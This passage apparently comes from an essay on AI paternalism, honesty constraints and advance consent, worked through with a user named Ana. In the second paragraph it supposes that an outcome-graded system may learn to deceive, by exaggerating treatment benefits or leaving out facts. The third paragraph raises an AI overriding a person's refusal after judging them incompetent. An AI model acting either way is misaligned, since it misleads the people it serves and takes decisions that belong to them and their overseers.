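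On this view, Ana's present wishes limit what a system may do to promote her good, but don't determine what her good is. The system will therefore sometimes knowingly leave her worse off than she could be. If she and Bea swapped desires, the system would act differently towards Ana, but its target for her would stay the same.

*Position* defends a narrower constraint, which forbids deception even when it would help. Its reason is that a system graded on outcomes may learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, or that leaving out a few facts gets someone to abandon a hopeless business plan. The constraint protects Ana from being tricked into the audition, but it wouldn't by itself stop an honest assistant from nagging her every morning or refusing to write the letter.

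Designers also have to specify which wishes a constraint protects. If a thirsty man is about to drink poison, hardly anyone would object to knocking the glass away and explaining afterwards, because he would agree at once. Nora, the depressed patient who wants nothing, has no wish to overrule, and someone has to decide about her treatment. Relatives, doctors and courts already make such decisions, and other people can challenge them. An AI system shouldn't be able to take over these decisions merely by judging someone incompetent, because if it is confident that music is good for Ana, it may count her refusal as a symptom.

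People can also give permission in advance. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that others define or enforce on their behalf. Ana could ask an assistant to keep her practising for a year, even on days when she complains. If she later wants to cancel, the assistant has to follow either her earlier wish or her later one. She could decide at the start how to handle this, for instance by agreeing that a cancellation takes effect after a week. That way, one bad evening wouldn't end the arrangement, but she could leave if she still wanted to.
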